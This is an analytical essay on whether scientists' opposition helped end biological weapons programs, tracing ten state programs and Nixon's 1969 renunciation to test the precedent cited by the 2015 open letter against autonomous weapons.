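# Do scientist-led weapons bans constrain states? The record of biological and chemical weapons, and military AI

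## What is the claim, and what evidence would bear it out?

On 28 July 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics released an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. As a precedent, they cited chemists and biologists, who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Scholars who study those weapons disagree about why governments gave them up. If scientists' opposition did little to end the earlier programs, the precedent gives little reason to hope that AI researchers can restrain armed forces now.

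### The 2015 letter and its precedent

The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover machines such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles, or drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. The signatories did not object to every military use of AI, and thought AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians. Their main worry was an arms race. They warned that if one major power pushed ahead, others would follow, and that because the weapons need no rare or costly materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators.

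More than 1,000 leading researchers had signed the letter by the day of its release, according to a signatory's article in The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics for the public. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, later gave the institute's count as 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other endorsers. The institute now shows 34,378 signatures. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) lists more than 14 current and past presidents of professional bodies in the field among the signatories, along with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his colleagues there. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky, from outside the field, also signed. The letter is good evidence of what many leading researchers thought but poor evidence of what they would refuse to do, since signing it did not commit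 anyone to turning down a job or a contract, as later pledges did.

In one short paragraph appealing to history, the signatories wrote that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and that they "have broadly supported international agreements that have successfully prohibited chemical and biological weapons". A reader can take three claims from this: that scientists supported the bans, that the bans succeeded, and that scientists' support helped the bans succeed.

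The claim about support is the easiest to accept, provided it keeps the signatories' qualifier "broadly". But scientists also helped to start the programs, and a profession can back a treaty against a weapon that its own members promoted a generation earlier. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, a 2025 article on why states take up these weapons, Cross and Carus name several scientific advisers who pressed governments to create biological programs, including Frederick Banting, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin.

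Success is more slippery, because "prohibited" can describe the law or the world. Nearly every state has joined the treaties, so the legal prohibition is about as complete as such things get. What states do is another matter. Cross and Carus cite the US government's compliance report of April 2025, in which officials stated that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programs. (An offensive program is organised state work to develop or make such weapons for use, as opposed to work on defence against them.)

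The signatories noted that scientists had supported the treaties and that the treaties had succeeded, but never wrote that the support caused the success. The precedent depends on that causal claim, because if the bans would have held without the scientists, their example gives AI researchers no reason to expect their own support to count for much. The article in The Conversation explains how a ban could work once governments have agreed to it. It concedes that a ban would not stop the technology, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon, but predicts enough stigma to deter regular armed forces and keep manufacturers from selling such weapons, as had happened with blinding lasers. It does not explain how researchers' opinions get governments to agree, and for that the reader has to turn to the history.

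### The weapons and the treaties

A biological weapon is a living organism or a toxin, with its means of delivery, used to harm people, animals or crops. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin. A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical, with its means of delivery, used to kill, injure or incapacitate. Under the legal definition in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but not in an artillery shell. This rule, called the "general purpose criterion", let governments ban chemical weapons while still allowing peaceful uses of the same chemicals.

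An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have found it hard to agree on a wording. On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without an operator's intervention. The chair told delegates that this was only "a working characterization", according to a United Nations transcript. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes the category very broad, since a literal reading could count a sensor or analytical software as part of a weapon merely because it might supply data to one.

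Military AI is an even broader category, covering any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and autonomous weapons. The 2015 signatories wanted to ban only one part of it. Their ban would not cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve if the officer's control is "meaningful", a word they did not define.

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol, one of four treaties that recur in this history, on 17 June 1925. It banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925). It did not ban making or storing either, so a state could comply and still hold a full arsenal. Zanders (2025) adds in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the parties, 146 of them by April 2025, were bound only toward one another, and that many kept the right to retaliate.

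The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its parties, which number 190 according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The treaty has no inspection system, but a party that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to the summary in *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

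The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans the possession of chemical weapons. States declare their stockpiles and relevant industrial sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors then visit and monitor them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. The convention has 193 parties, and the OPCW reports that every stockpile they declared has been destroyed.

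The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which governments attach protocols on particular weapons. One protocol, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before anyone had used one in war. According to UNODA, an expert group under the CCW has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In November 2026, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a conference of the parties had failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

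### Four ways a program can end

A government may give up a weapon because scientists persuade it that the weapon is wrong or too dangerous to have, or because a treaty obliges it to. It may also decide for itself that the weapon costs too much or has too little military utility, meaning what the government or its armed forces believe the weapon would add to the weapons they already have. Or others may force it to close the program by defeating the state in war, imposing inspectors on it or overthrowing its leaders.

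The hope that scientists could restrain weapons programmes is a century old. According to Zanders, Britain raised poison gas at the League of Nations in 1920, partly to mobilise scientists against the development of new agents. The military officers on the League's advisory commission replied that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The following year Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, proposed an appeal to scientists to publish all their research on war gases. He reasoned that if every nation shared the knowledge, using the weapon would become impracticable. The League's Assembly unanimously sent the idea to a commission for study. The Geneva Protocol, which governments signed in 1925, did not restrict research or production.

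Scholars mostly argue about whether morality or usefulness explains why states forgo these weapons. One camp credits a taboo, a shared belief that using or having a weapon is wrong however useful it is. Scientists may help to spread that belief, and treaties may put it into law. Cross and Carus, in the other camp, judge that the limited utility of biological weapons "almost certainly outweighs" any taboo in explaining why so few states have programs. Armies have hardly ever used these weapons, most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon, and France, Britain and the United States dropped theirs and relied on nuclear weapons instead. Cross and Carus add that states are happy to sign treaties giving up weapons that seem useless, particularly if doing so improves their diplomatic standing. On that view, a treaty largely records decisions that governments had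 already made.

This argument wrongly leaves out force. Cross and Carus themselves mention, in a footnote, that the Rhodesian and South African programs ended largely because of regime change. Losing power is not the same as deciding against a weapon on moral or military grounds, so it is a mistake to count the end of such a program as evidence that the taboo worked or that the weapon was useless.

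The lessons for AI depend on why the weapons programs ended. If scientists persuaded governments to end them, AI researchers have some power over governments even without a treaty. If treaties ended them, researchers would do best to use their influence to get one. If governments lost interest in weapons they found useless, a researcher norm (a shared expectation within a profession about which work its members should refuse) may hold only where the armed forces did not much want the weapon anyway. But the 2015 signatories expected every significant military power to want autonomous weapons. Force, the fourth possible cause, is the least promising for AI because no outside power can disarm the United States or China.

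### Telling the causes apart

Dates are the simplest evidence. A treaty obligation cannot have ended a program that closed before the treaty existed. The BWC opened for signature in 1972, and by Cross and Carus's account all the Western biological programs, including the American one that President Nixon renounced in 1969, were over by the end of the 1960s. The Geneva Protocol was much older, but it did not prohibit states from having the weapons. Dates can mislead, however, because a government may drop a weapon early to help bring about a treaty it wants, and a program that closes after a treaty might have closed without one.

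The best evidence of a government's motives is what officials wrote to one another while they were deciding. Minutes and memoranda are more reliable than speeches, in which a government has good reason to present a small sacrifice as a noble one. But few such records are available. "In most cases, we have no insight into these decisions", Cross and Carus write. They know that Mussolini came to support Italy's biological weapons program, but not whether he knew about it when it began. Any general account therefore relies heavily on the few governments that opened their archives, and those governments may not be typical.

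Where documents are missing, comparing cases helps. If the same scientists opposed two similar weapons and the government gave up only one, their opposition cannot by itself explain the difference. This check matters for the letter because its signatories cited only bans they considered successes, and a list of successes doesn't show how often scientists' opposition fails. From physics, they chose the treaties on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers. But physicists have also campaigned against nuclear weapons on the ground and at sea, and nine states still have nuclear weapons.

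The last check is whether the states that signed complied. The Soviet Union, one of the BWC's three official custodians, ran a biological weapons program for more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people in it. Cross and Carus put the largest number of offensive biological programs at any one time at ten, in the late 1970s, just after the BWC took effect. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty ending programs by its own force, though it does not prove ten cases of cheating, since some of those states may not have joined. A clean record is also weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because biological work for war is almost indistinguishable from civilian research. American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet program as the Cold War was ending.

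Even with good evidence, it will not always be possible to separate the causes, because one can work through another. A taboo, for example, can affect a calculation that looks purely practical. Cross and Carus include the political damage from breaking a norm among the factors governments weigh when considering a biological weapon, and they take the secrecy of nearly all the programs as a sign that norms influence how governments see these weapons.

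Scientists can also influence a government's judgment of a weapon's utility. A defence minister might ask a panel of biologists whether an anthrax bomb would be worth having. Suppose they answer that wind and sunlight would make its effects unpredictable and that the country's nuclear weapons already deter any enemy it might be aimed at. The minister cancels the bomb and records the reason as "no military value". A historian who reads only that record will attribute the decision to utility, while the biologists may remember talking the government out of germ warfare. Both are right, but the biologists succeeded as technical advisers, and they might have failed if the bomb had looked likely to work. Advisers who promoted biological programs had the same kind of influence. According to Cross and Carus, they often had only vague notions of what the weapons would be good for, and in some programs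 the search for a military purpose came after the work had begun. So where both scientists and utility appear in the record, the test is whether the government would have made the same decision if its advisers had said that the weapon was wrong but would work.

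## How did most biological weapons programs end?

Nobody has a complete list of the states that have tried to build biological weapons, or of why each one stopped. Cross and Carus, working partly from their own unpublished research, count about two dozen countries that have organised a program since 1900. Paxton and Yassif's introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2024) cites an earlier survey by Carus, which lists 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915. Of those, 18 probably never had a program, three only considered one, and 23 had one or probably did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, counts "at least 12". *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives program dates for 11 states, taken from two historical reviews.

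Only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread biological agents over large areas. According to Cross and Carus, most programs after 1945 belonged to intelligence and security services, which wanted biological agents for assassination rather than battle.

Seven states had biological weapons programs between the world wars, and the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Paxton and Yassif write that most states had abandoned their programs by the time they signed the BWC. The late peak is compatible with this, because new programs were starting as old ones closed. Rhodesia and Iraq, for example, both began theirs in the mid-1970s. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes a "clear trend away from large states pursuing biological weapons" after the BWC, and mentions norms as a purported cause. That explanation fits the dates less well, because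 the Western programs had closed before the treaty took effect and the Soviet program, the largest, continued under it.

### The argument from low utility

Cross and Carus argue that low utility explains this record better than norms do. Part of their evidence is that the weapons have rarely been used. The only large-scale case is Japan's campaign against the Chinese in the Second World War, and the few smaller attacks achieved little or nothing. They also note that the number of programs has not risen, even though the norms against these weapons have arguably come under growing challenge. If norms had been the main restraint on governments, one would expect more programs as the norms weakened.

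Non-use alone does little to show that governments think biological weapons useless. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet few people conclude that governments think nuclear weapons useless. Cross and Carus answer that nuclear weapons deter. Deterrence requires a government to announce what it has, whereas governments hide their biological weapons, partly because of the norm. The comparison over time is a better argument, but it relies on a count of programs that secrecy makes unreliable. Cross and Carus themselves doubt that intelligence agencies can detect a small covert program, so the number could have risen without outsiders noticing.

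They acknowledge how little anyone knows. Only the United States and Egypt ever disclosed a biological capability while they had one. Numerous reports mention a possible Taiwanese program in the 1970s and 1980s but give no details, although much is known about Taiwan's equally secretive nuclear program. With so little information, it is hard to be confident in their judgement that, among the reasons for having a program, utility "probably has had the greatest weight". They infer this from governments' actions because, in most cases, they have no direct evidence of governments' reasoning.

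The low utility of biological weapons also better explains why most governments never started a program than why the others stopped. Cross and Carus accept that biological agents have some value for covert killing, since investigators struggle to prove who was responsible. A security service that wanted to poison a dissident would not lose interest because germ bombs made poor battlefield weapons. Finding out why programs closed requires looking at each one individually.

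### Ten documented cases

The table covers ten states for which historians have some evidence. Most of the end dates come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and most of the scientists' names from Cross and Carus. "Joined" means that the state ratified or acceded to the BWC, since several states signed years earlier. The last column is a rough grade of how well the evidence supports the cause given.

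| State | Program ended | Joined the BWC | Immediate cause | Scientists' part | Certainty about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1918, and again in 1945 | 1972 (East), 1983 (West) | Defeat in war | No known part in the ending | High |
| Japan | 1945 | 1982 | Defeat in war | Ishii Shiro promoted it | High |
| Britain | About 1957 | 1975 | Loss of interest as nuclear weapons arrived | Paul Fildes promoted it | Fairly high |
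| Canada | 1969 | 1972 | Unclear; the United States stopped in the same year | Frederick Banting promoted it | Low |
| France | 1940; later program between 1964 and 1972 | 1984 | German invasion; later, cost and the atomic bomb | Pasteur Institute collaborated between the wars | Medium; end date disputed |
| United States | 1969 (toxins 1970) | 1975 | President Nixon's decision | George Merck and Ira Baldwin promoted it; other scientists later opposed it | High on the decision, disputed on the motive |
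| Soviet Union | Officially 1992 | 1975 | Collapse of the state, with foreign pressure | Scientists who defected exposed it | Low; it may not have ended fully |
| Rhodesia | By 1980 | 1990, as Zimbabwe | End of white-minority rule | Robert Symington proposed it | Medium; few records |
| South Africa | Between 1993 and 1995 | 1975 | President de Klerk's order during the transition to majority rule | Wouter Basson promoted and ran it | Medium |
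| Iraq | 1991; main plant destroyed in 1996 | 1991 | Defeat in war, then UN inspection | Government scientists ran it | High |

For six of the ten states, Cross and Carus name at least one scientific adviser who pushed to start the program. Scientists' opposition is a plausible cause of the program's end only for the United States and perhaps, by extension, Canada.

The dates when states joined the BWC also offer little evidence that the treaty ended their programs. Germany, Japan, Britain, Canada, France and the United States all joined after their programs had ended. The Soviet Union continued its program after joining. South Africa joined in 1975 and started its program six years later. Iraq signed in 1972 but ratified only after it lost a war and the UN Security Council called on it to do so.

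### Britain and France turn to nuclear weapons

Britain's wartime program grew out of fear that Germany had one. A team under Paul Fildes, a bacteriologist at the Porton Down research station, prepared cattle cakes laced with anthrax so that Britain could retaliate by killing German livestock. The government's interest increased after the war. The Air Staff wanted an anti-personnel biological bomb by 1955, and scientists tested pathogens at sea and studied how to produce them in bulk.

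Meanwhile, Britain was getting nuclear weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952, and in June 1954 Winston Churchill's Defence Policy Committee authorised a hydrogen bomb. The biological bomb never entered service. In 2003, a defence minister told Parliament that Britain had abandoned its offensive biological and chemical programs "in the late 1950s" (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 June 2003 vol 407 cc541-2W*). Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 1957.

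The minister gave only a vague date, and the program seems to have ended gradually. Brian Balmer's *Britain and Biological Warfare* follows it through 35 years of government committee papers. A reviewer of the book notes repeated delays in approval, gaps in policy, shortages of money and considerable ambivalence about offensive work. The program seems to have ended more because it lost out on funding than because the government decided germ warfare was wrong.

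Moral objections from scientists had little chance to affect the outcome, because the government kept its policy secret. In November 1955, an MP asked the Minister of Defence, Selwyn Lloyd, what instructions he had issued on developing chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Lloyd replied that it "would not be in the public interest" to disclose such information (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 November 1955 vol 546 c421*). The scientists who knew most about the program worked on it or advised it. Their reports on how hard the weapon was to make may well have influenced ministers, but as technical advice rather than as moral objections.

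France followed a similar course. According to the wiki article *France/Biological weapons*, which draws on the historian Olivier Lepick, the army resumed biological work in 1947 with at most 15 researchers, mainly military vets. They worked on botulinum toxin, ricin and anthrax, and trials between 1948 and 1952 gave "mixed" results. A 1954 report still described wide uses for biological weapons, from worsening battlefield wounds to attacking towns, ports and livestock regions. In 1956 France decided to acquire the atomic bomb, and funding for chemical and biological weapons immediately fell sharply.

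In 1962, however, France decided to relaunch its program after discovering how far the American and Soviet programs had advanced. For some months the army worked on agents meant to make enemy soldiers ill without killing them. The program fell into disuse from 1964, again for budgetary reasons. The relaunch shows that states may return to weapons they gave up for practical reasons. France had cut its program because it expected to have a better weapon, not because it had decided biological weapons were wrong, so it could change its mind when rivals made progress.

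Accounts differ on when the French program ended. Cross and Carus place the end of all the Western programs before 1970, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 1972. Lepick writes that France gradually gave up offensive work after 1964, and that the legal ban of 1972 only confirmed an "implicit decision". That ban was a French law. The wiki article confuses it with the BWC, which France did not sign in 1972 and joined in 1984. Aucouturier (2020), in *Biological Warfare*, argues that the institutional separation between chemical and biological weapons is misleading, because both served a single project of striking selectively at living things with poisons or pathogens. If so, any end date for the biological part alone is somewhat artificial. Cost and the atomic bomb had probably ended the offensive program in practice by the mid-1960s.

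### South Africa and Rhodesia change governments

Rhodesia's white-minority government was fighting a guerrilla war when Robert Symington proposed a chemical and biological weapons program, probably in 1975 or 1976. According to *Rhodesia and weapons of mass destruction*, Symington reportedly took the idea to the defence minister, P. K. van der Byl, who recommended it to the prime minister, Ian Smith. After consulting the war cabinet, Smith gave the job to the Central Intelligence Organisation, which worked through a police section attached to the Selous Scouts, a special forces unit. It is unclear how closely the leaders were involved because so few documents and witnesses survive. The program did not outlast white rule, which ended in 1980.

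South Africa's program, Project Coast, began in 1981. The government presented it as defensive, but it had offensive features from the start, according to NTI's *South Africa Biological Overview*. Under Wouter Basson, it obtained materials through front companies at home and abroad, and its staff put anthrax in cigarettes, botulinum toxin in milk and the poison paraoxon in whisky. The likely user was the Civil Co-operation Bureau, a covert organisation the government had set up to kill perceived enemies. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief 1* also says the program focused on poisons for assassination.

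A change in government explains this ending better than low utility does, since the security services had a use for the poisons. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and began negotiating an end to apartheid. In late 1992, after an inquiry into covert military operations, he suspended or retired 23 officers. According to NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*, he also ordered Project Coast dismantled. NTI gives the date as 1983, which must be a slip for 1993, since de Klerk was not president in 1983. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 1994, and the Bradford brief gives 1995. NTI's *South Africa Biological Chronology* (2010) warns that such disagreements are common in this field.

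Cross and Carus attribute the end of South Africa's program largely to regime change. That is reasonable, even though nobody had defeated South Africa and de Klerk was still in office, because the people the program had treated as enemies were about to win an election. De Klerk's government had also dismantled its nuclear bombs before handing over power. But it could equally be said that the government examined a weapon it no longer needed and gave it up.

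There is little sign that scientists' objections led South Africa to close its program. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb, who wrote the overview *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000), took part in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's investigation of the program in 1997 and 1998. The program had already closed by then, so the investigation could expose what the scientists had done but could not stop them.

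### War and inspectors disarm Iraq

Iraq's program began around 1974. The Bradford brief attributes it to perceived threats from Iran and Israel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq rushed to turn its agents into weapons, filling bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and other agents. It did not use these weapons in the war that followed.

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. In April, the UN Security Council required Iraq to destroy its biological weapons as a term of the ceasefire and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the country. Iraq denied having any biological weapons, and outsiders did not discover how far the program had advanced until 1995 (Binder, 2002). That July, Iraq admitted to UNSCOM that it had produced biological agents for war. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programs,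 defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled weapons with the agents. In 1996, inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, the main production plant. Iraq maintained that it had destroyed the weapons themselves in 1991, and American teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons.

Iraq lost a war and had to let UN inspectors in, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003. Even under sanctions and with inspectors in the country, his regime concealed its offensive program for four years. Regime change therefore can't explain the end of Iraq's program, although Cross and Carus list it in a footnote with Rhodesia's and South Africa's as one that had ended by the 1990s largely for that reason.

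### Counting the causes

Force ended five of the ten programs, those of Germany, Japan, Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq, if regime change counts as force. Britain, Canada, France and the United States ended theirs based on their own judgement of what the weapon was worth. Britain, France and the United States had nuclear weapons, and Canada was allied to all three.

No single cause explains what happened to the Soviet program. President Yeltsin declared it over in 1992, after the Soviet state collapsed. But according to *Nuclear blindness*, the American and British governments were still challenging Russia about it in 1993, and Western experts had been unable to visit the defence ministry's laboratories. American officials believe Russia has an offensive program today.

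Several other cases could be classified differently. South Africa's closure could count as de Klerk's own judgement. The Soviet ending could count as regime change, a new government's judgement or late compliance with the BWC. If the French ending is dated to 1972, it could be credited to the international move towards a ban, though France remained outside the treaty. If scientists persuaded Nixon, they deserve credit for the American ending and perhaps for the Canadian one too. The table gives the first count, then the fewest and most cases that could be attributed to each cause.

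| Cause | First count | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' persuasion | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Treaty | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Government's own judgement | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Force, including regime change | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Unclassified | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No single cause accounts for most of the ten states unless South Africa and the Soviet Union are both counted under force, or both under the government's own judgement. Force accounts for a slightly larger share if endings are counted instead of states. Germany lost programs through defeat in both 1918 and 1945. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), the German invasion of 1940 also ended an earlier French program, which included a plan to mass-produce Colorado potato beetles, a crop pest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list another French effort that stopped in 1926, for uncertain reasons, and resumed in 1935. Force then accounts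 for seven of 13 endings, which is a majority only if South Africa is counted under force.

These ten cases do not establish how most of the world's biological weapons programs ended. Carus's survey includes 23 states, so ten would not be a majority even if all of them had ended the same way. The sample probably also exaggerates the role of force, because victors and successor governments expose fallen regimes' programs, while a program that lapsed quietly under a surviving dictatorship may leave no public record.

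Most of the ten documented programs did not end because of scientists or treaties, but the evidence does not support a claim about what did end most of them. Even if every doubtful case is counted in their favour, scientists and treaties together account for four of the ten. Scientists could be credited with at most two, and both cases depend on what persuaded Nixon in 1969.

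## Did scientists persuade the United States to give up biological weapons?

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Thousands of scientists had petitioned the previous president about these weapons. One of the petition's organisers, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had since been writing papers for Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Nixon's decision is probably the best candidate for a case in which scientists persuaded a government to give up biological weapons. The documents suggest they influenced it, mostly by giving officials an argument that a nuclear power could accept without giving up much.

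The program Nixon ended was large and technically successful. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a test site in Utah, and an Arkansas plant that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. The arsenal included the lethal bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three agents meant to make people ill, and two fungi that destroy wheat and rice. The agents did not keep well, so the Army replaced them every year. Officially, the lethal agents were meant to deter a biological attack or retaliate against one. The government also kept the option of using the others first, although its policy on this was "uncertain and poorly defined".

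### From a petition to a scandal

Meselson came to the subject in the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He told the story at 94 in the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked a colonel why the Army was making anthrax spores, and the colonel said they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason not to have them. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, and the United States would lose that advantage if a cheap substitute became available to everyone. He wrote papers for the agency, and its director took the question to the White House, where officials replied that they were too busy.

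*Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) quotes an observer who pointed out in 1964 that great powers benefit from keeping war "very expensive", an argument that requires no expertise in biology.

In September 1966, Meselson and John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, organised a petition to President Lyndon Johnson. The signatories were worried about both chemical and biological weapons, especially the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. They wrote that the barriers to using such weapons "must not be allowed to break down". More than 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). Newspapers covered the petition, helped by Meselson's personal notes to journalists, but Johnson did not reply publicly or change any policy. Wright notes that American spokesmen began to talk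 of a no-first-use policy for lethal agents in the mid-1960s, possibly because of growing criticism. Even if the petition contributed to that, the United States kept its factories and stockpiles.

An accident drew more attention. In 1968, the Army released nerve agent at its Utah test site, and about 3,000 sheep died nearby over the next two weeks. The Army was reluctant to admit it had been testing anything, then blamed another cause, and eventually paid compensation without accepting responsibility. In February 1969, NBC broadcast a documentary about the sheep and the Army's habit of dumping old chemical weapons at sea. Congressman Richard McCarthy, who watched it with his wife, later wrote that when she asked what he knew about the weapons program, he answered "Nothing". He became one of the program's leading critics in Congress.

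On 30 April 1969, Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session. The senators knew very little about the subject. One asked whether an aerosol was something you buy in a can, and the chairman, William Fulbright, asked whether the United States had joined the 1925 Geneva treaty. Meselson told them that germs were a "totally unpredictable weapon" and of no use to a country with nuclear weapons. The committee later published an edited transcript, which newspapers covered under headlines about horrors.

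That same day, Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, wrote to Kissinger that he was "increasingly concerned" about the chemical and biological programs and wanted the National Security Council, the president's forum of senior foreign policy and defense officials, to examine them. Laird may well have been responding to the journalists and members of Congress whom the accident had alarmed; he can hardly have been responding to testimony given in secret a few hours earlier. Scientists had helped inform those journalists and members of Congress, but neither Meselson's early papers nor the 1966 petition had led to a review before the sheep died.

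### The review and the rival papers

Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May, according to documents listed in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Congress kept up the pressure during the review. A Senate committee voted to remove the entire $16 million budget for offensive chemical and biological research, Wright reports, and in August senators restricted open-air tests and required regular reports on spending. In July, a nerve gas leak at an American base on Okinawa sickened 25 people and revealed that the United States was storing chemical weapons there without the Japanese government's knowledge.

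Laird supported the Senate's August restrictions, but he wanted to keep chemical weapons, the only part of the program he thought worth saving. The summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show him telling his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programs together. In November he complained to the National Security Council that people who were against biological warfare "also go against chemical warfare". Separating the two would allow him to give up biological weapons without endangering the chemical program.

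Britain also favoured separating biological from chemical weapons. In July, it proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons, which it believed governments would accept more readily than one covering both. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty.

The scientists made a similar distinction when they advised the government. On 25 July, Meselson and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and arms control experts in Massachusetts. Michael Guhin, who worked for Kissinger, attended. The president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, sent Kissinger a summary (Slater, 1969). The group thought that biological weapons added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent and that their effects were too uncertain. But it accepted that a limited chemical deterrent in Europe "might appear to be reasonable" while the Soviet Union had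 a stockpile. James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the United States renounce biological weapons on its own, while keeping the right to answer a biological attack by other means. Nixon's decision four months later closely resembled this proposal, although Wiggins also wanted to stop the research.

In September, Meselson sent Kissinger a 13-page paper, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*. He wrote that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people over several thousand square miles. But he argued that because American nuclear forces could already destroy an enemy's population, the United States would lose nothing by giving up the option to use lethal germs first, and that its main interest was to keep other countries from acquiring them. He thought incapacitating germs were less reliable, since an attack might unexpectedly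 kill many people or make too few ill to matter. He was more accommodating on lethal gas, accepting that the ability to retaliate with it helped to remove an enemy's advantage in using it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep the biological program and expand the chemical one. They argued that the Soviet Union was working on both kinds of weapon and that the United States should be able to retaliate with the same kinds without resorting to nuclear war. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a body of outside scientists, disagreed about the biological weapons. Its members, with Meselson's help, wrote that germs were unpredictable, hard to store and too slow to make people ill, so a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Laird's own analysts in the Pentagon largely followed the scientists and recommended only the research needed for defence.

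Laird then unexpectedly withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper. Historians credit the science advisers' report with influencing him, and this is probably the best evidence that scientists changed anyone's mind in 1969. It shows them persuading the defense secretary, over his military advisers' objections, when he already had political reasons to want the biological program gone.

### The November decision

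By the end of October, officials had accepted Laird's separation of biological from chemical weapons. Minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019) record that the Council's Review Group directed that the main policy paper's 11 issues be sorted under biological warfare, chemical warfare and the Geneva Protocol's application to tear gas and herbicides. The revised version, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), called it "essential" to keep the distinctions between the two kinds of weapon clearly in mind.

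The National Security Council met on 18 November. Only General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping a biological arsenal, and he did not press the point. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told the meeting that the public was very interested in the subject and that "the value of a BW retaliatory capability is not clear". Nixon agreed with the majority. He added that "the public relations aspect is very important" and asked for a statement presenting the decision as an example of leadership, made with national security in mind.

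A week later, Nixon publicly justified the decision by citing the "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) contains the orders Kissinger sent to the departments. The United States would renounce all biological warfare, lethal or not, but its defensive research could still include any offensive work needed to design defences. The chemical program would continue, to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon reaffirmed the promise not to use lethal chemicals first and extended it to incapacitating ones, but exempted tear gas and herbicides. Officials were told to stop using the term "CBW", as Laird had wanted.

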